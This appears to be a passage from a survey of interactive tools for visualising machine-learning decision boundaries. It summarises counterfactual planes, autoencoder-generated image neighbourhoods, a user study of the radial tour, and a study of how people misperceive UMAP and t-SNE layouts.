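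Sohns and colleagues compared their planes with two kinds of decision map on four datasets. They measured the distance from each case to the nearest visible counterfactual, adding up the absolute changes in all the variables. They also ran an optimiser to find a close counterfactual anywhere in the space, and calculated how well the visible distances correlated with the optimiser's. The table gives the results for their planes and for the better-performing map on distance, which uses a neural network as its inverse projection:

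| Dataset | Distance, map | Distance, plane | Correlation, map | Correlation, plane |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 12.30 | 11.92 | 0.14 | 0.47 |
| Diabetes | 7.18 | 5.07 | −0.05 | 0.37 |
| Robot navigation | 22.33 | 14.97 | 0.04 | 0.17 |
| Space shuttle | 9.90 | 7.57 | 0.19 | 0.10 |

The planes showed closer counterfactuals on every dataset. But the correlations were low. The highest was 0.47, so the visible distances account for at most about 22% of the variation in the optimiser's distances. A case that looks far from the boundary on its plane may therefore still have a close counterfactual in another direction.

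Sohns and colleagues' program computed a 300 by 300 grid of predictions in under 0.3 seconds, so a user can zoom and pan without a long wait. They designed it for tables with fewer than 30 variables, and they say that a user can distinguish only about eight classes by colour. For images, they would need a different way to choose the plane and to describe what changes along it.

### Neighbours made by a generative model

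Zeng, Song and colleagues (2021), in *Human-in-the-loop model explanation via verbatim boundary identification in generated neighborhoods*, generate images near a given case instead of taking a planar slice through it in pixel space. They use a variational autoencoder, which, like LCIP, pairs an encoder E with a decoder D. The latent vector between them has 10 numbers for MNIST and 20 for Fashion-MNIST.

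For an image x0, the program computes z0 = E(x0) and changes one latent number at a time in equal steps. It decodes each new vector, runs the classifier on the resulting image, and colours the image by the predicted class. The user looks through these rows of images, picks two dimensions a and b that produce interesting changes, and gets a grid of the images

D(z0 + s·e_a + t·e_b),

where e_a and e_b are unit vectors along the chosen dimensions. The colours change where the grid crosses the decision boundary. A smaller step makes the grid cover a narrower range of images in more detail.

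The program can also morph between classes. It finds the training images closest to x0 in latent space, one from the true class and one from the class the network predicted, and generates a series of images leading from one towards the other through x0. The printed algorithm takes the straight direction from one neighbour to the other and applies it at z0, but a path that passes through both neighbours and z0 would normally need to bend at z0.

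In one example, a classifier had labelled a handwritten 4 as a 9. Changes along three latent dimensions crossed the boundary between the two digits. Zeng and colleagues describe these as visible changes in the loop's sharpness, the loop's size and the straightness of the line. From a closer grid, they concluded that an open top helps the classifier recognise a 4, while rounded lines make it more likely to predict a 9. In Fashion-MNIST, they examined a sandal that the classifier mistook for an ankle boot, and attributed the error to the sandal's boot-like shape and particular blank areas.

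Most of the images look like real digits or clothes, which is an advantage over a plane through pixel space. A user can judge whether the 4 just before the decision boundary still looks like a 4, but can rarely do so when two images are blended pixel by pixel. The directions also change many pixels together, so one control can open a loop or straighten a stroke.

But the decoder determines which part of the boundary a user can see. As with LCIP, the length of the code limits how many dimensions the images can cover, here 10 for MNIST, and adversarial perturbations usually lie outside those dimensions. A user could therefore see a wide band of correctly classified 4s around an image that the network would classify as a 9 after a tiny change.

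As on a decision map, even the original image appears only as a reconstruction, D(z0). Zeng and colleagues acknowledge that reconstruction loses some detail and that they did not measure how much. If the classifier labels x0 a 9 but D(z0) a 4, the grid no longer contains the error the user wanted to explain. The program should show both images and both predictions before the user starts exploring.

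The scale also varies, as it does on a decision map, so the number of steps to the boundary does not measure its distance. One latent dimension often changes several features at once, so opening a loop may also alter the slant. To check which feature matters, a user could edit only the loop in the original image and run the classifier again. The user could also train a second autoencoder and repeat the search to see whether the same visible change still crosses the boundary.

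### A controlled test of the radial tour

The examples above come from the people who built the tools. *A Study on the Benefit of a User-Controlled Radial Tour* tested whether steering a radial tour, the single-variable animation that spinifex produces, improves perception. According to the paper, there was no empirical evidence of such a benefit before this test.

Spyrison, Cook and Marriott (2023), in *A Study on a User-Controlled Radial Tour for Variable Importance*, recruited 108 people online, all of whom reported at least an undergraduate degree. Few were familiar with any of the displays. Each person completed two trials with each of three displays, for 648 trials in total:

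- With principal components, the user chose which two of the first four components to plot.
- With the grand tour, the user watched a 15-second animation along a random path, up to four times, with no control over the path.
- With the radial tour, the user chose which variable to rotate.

The simulated data had four variables and three clusters in the first trial, and six variables and four clusters in the second. Participants had up to 60 seconds to tick every variable that contributed more than average to the separation between two marked clusters.

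To score an answer, Spyrison and colleagues calculated each variable's share of the distance between the two cluster means and subtracted 1/p, the share it would have if all p variables contributed equally. They squared each difference, restored its original sign, and added up the values for the ticked variables. If one of four variables accounts for all the separation, ticking it alone scores 0.75² ≈ 0.56, ticking all four scores 0.56 − 3 × 0.25² ≈ 0.38, and ticking none scores 0.

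For the simplest cluster shape and four variables, one of which separated the clusters, the statistical model estimated an average score of 0.10 with principal components, 0.16 with the grand tour and 0.24 with the radial tour. The radial tour's advantage over principal components was 0.14, with a standard error of 0.04. The grand tour's advantage over principal components was 0.06, which could easily be due to chance. The evidence that the radial tour beats the grand tour is weaker than the evidence that it beats principal components.

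The benefit depended on how the simulation divided the separation between variables. The table compares the estimated gain with the highest score that the formula allows when the remaining variables contribute nothing:

| Division between two variables | Highest score, 4 variables | Highest score, 6 variables | Gain over principal components |
|---|---|---|---|
| All on one | 0.56 | 0.69 | 0.14 |
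| About two thirds and one third | 0.16 | 0.26 | 0.02 |
| Equal | 0.13 | 0.22 | 0.08 |

The gain almost disappeared with the uneven division. Spyrison and colleagues suggest that the starting view may have given too little weight to the variable with the smaller share. The lower maximum could explain some of the drop, but not all of it, because the equal division had an even lower maximum and a larger estimated gain.

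A quarter of the answers took about 7 seconds or less, half took about 21 or less, and three quarters took 30 or less. These times combine the three displays, so they do not show whether the radial tour was faster. The grand tour's animation lasted about 14 seconds, so some people may have answered without seeing all of it.

Afterwards, 84 participants completed a survey, in which they preferred the radial tour to both alternatives. There was weaker evidence that they also found it easier than the grand tour and felt more confident with it.

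The experiment supports giving users control when they need to find which variable separates two groups. It does not isolate the effect of control, because the displays also showed different projections. The radial tour changed one variable at a time, which closely matched the task, while the grand tour's random path might have missed the separation. In the trials with six variables, the principal component display also left out two of the six components.

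### From clusters to decision boundaries

Participants in the radial tour study judged labelled clusters, and the study included no classifier. To judge a neural network's boundary, a user has to say where the prediction changes, including in regions with no data. Naming variables also helps much less when the variables are 784 pixels. A more direct test would give people a trained network, ask which of two inputs needs the smaller change to flip the prediction, and check their answers against an adversarial search. Some participants would steer the view and others would see fixed slices.

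A more recent experiment tested how people interpret nonlinear layouts, which many decision maps use. In *Perception and Misperception of Clustering in Nonlinear Dimension Reduction*, a thesis chapter, 127 people compared a fixed layout with a tour and decided whether both showed the same data. The analysis covers 1,905 trials in which both displays did show the same data. All the datasets had four dimensions and three clusters.

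When the clusters were farther apart, people recognised the match more often with UMAP but less often with t-SNE. From the least to the most separated data, the estimated odds of a correct answer roughly tripled for UMAP and fell by a factor of about 14 for t-SNE. In one dataset, t-SNE split a cluster in two and made the gaps between clusters look small, while the tour clearly showed three groups. A decision map built on that layout could mislead a user because of the layout alone. But the experiment did not include decision maps, and it compared people's answers across layouts, not with and without steering.

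The people who tried LCIP steered a generated surface, but only to edit images. The published evidence for the three systems that start from one case consists of worked examples and, for CoFFi, the computed comparison of distances. Sohns and colleagues say that their program still needs a study with both novices and experts.

*dtour* also relies on usage scenarios. In one, its developers compared maps of three million scientific papers made from four language models' representations. They selected a compact group of about 1,200 papers in one map and saw it scatter in the other three. About 84% of these papers were on physics education, and the developers suggest that that map's model had grouped them by writing style. The scenario shows that people who know the program well can find interesting patterns with it. To measure the benefit of steering, one would have to give the same four maps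 to two groups of new users, one using *dtour* and the other using fixed plots side by side, and count how many in each group found the papers.
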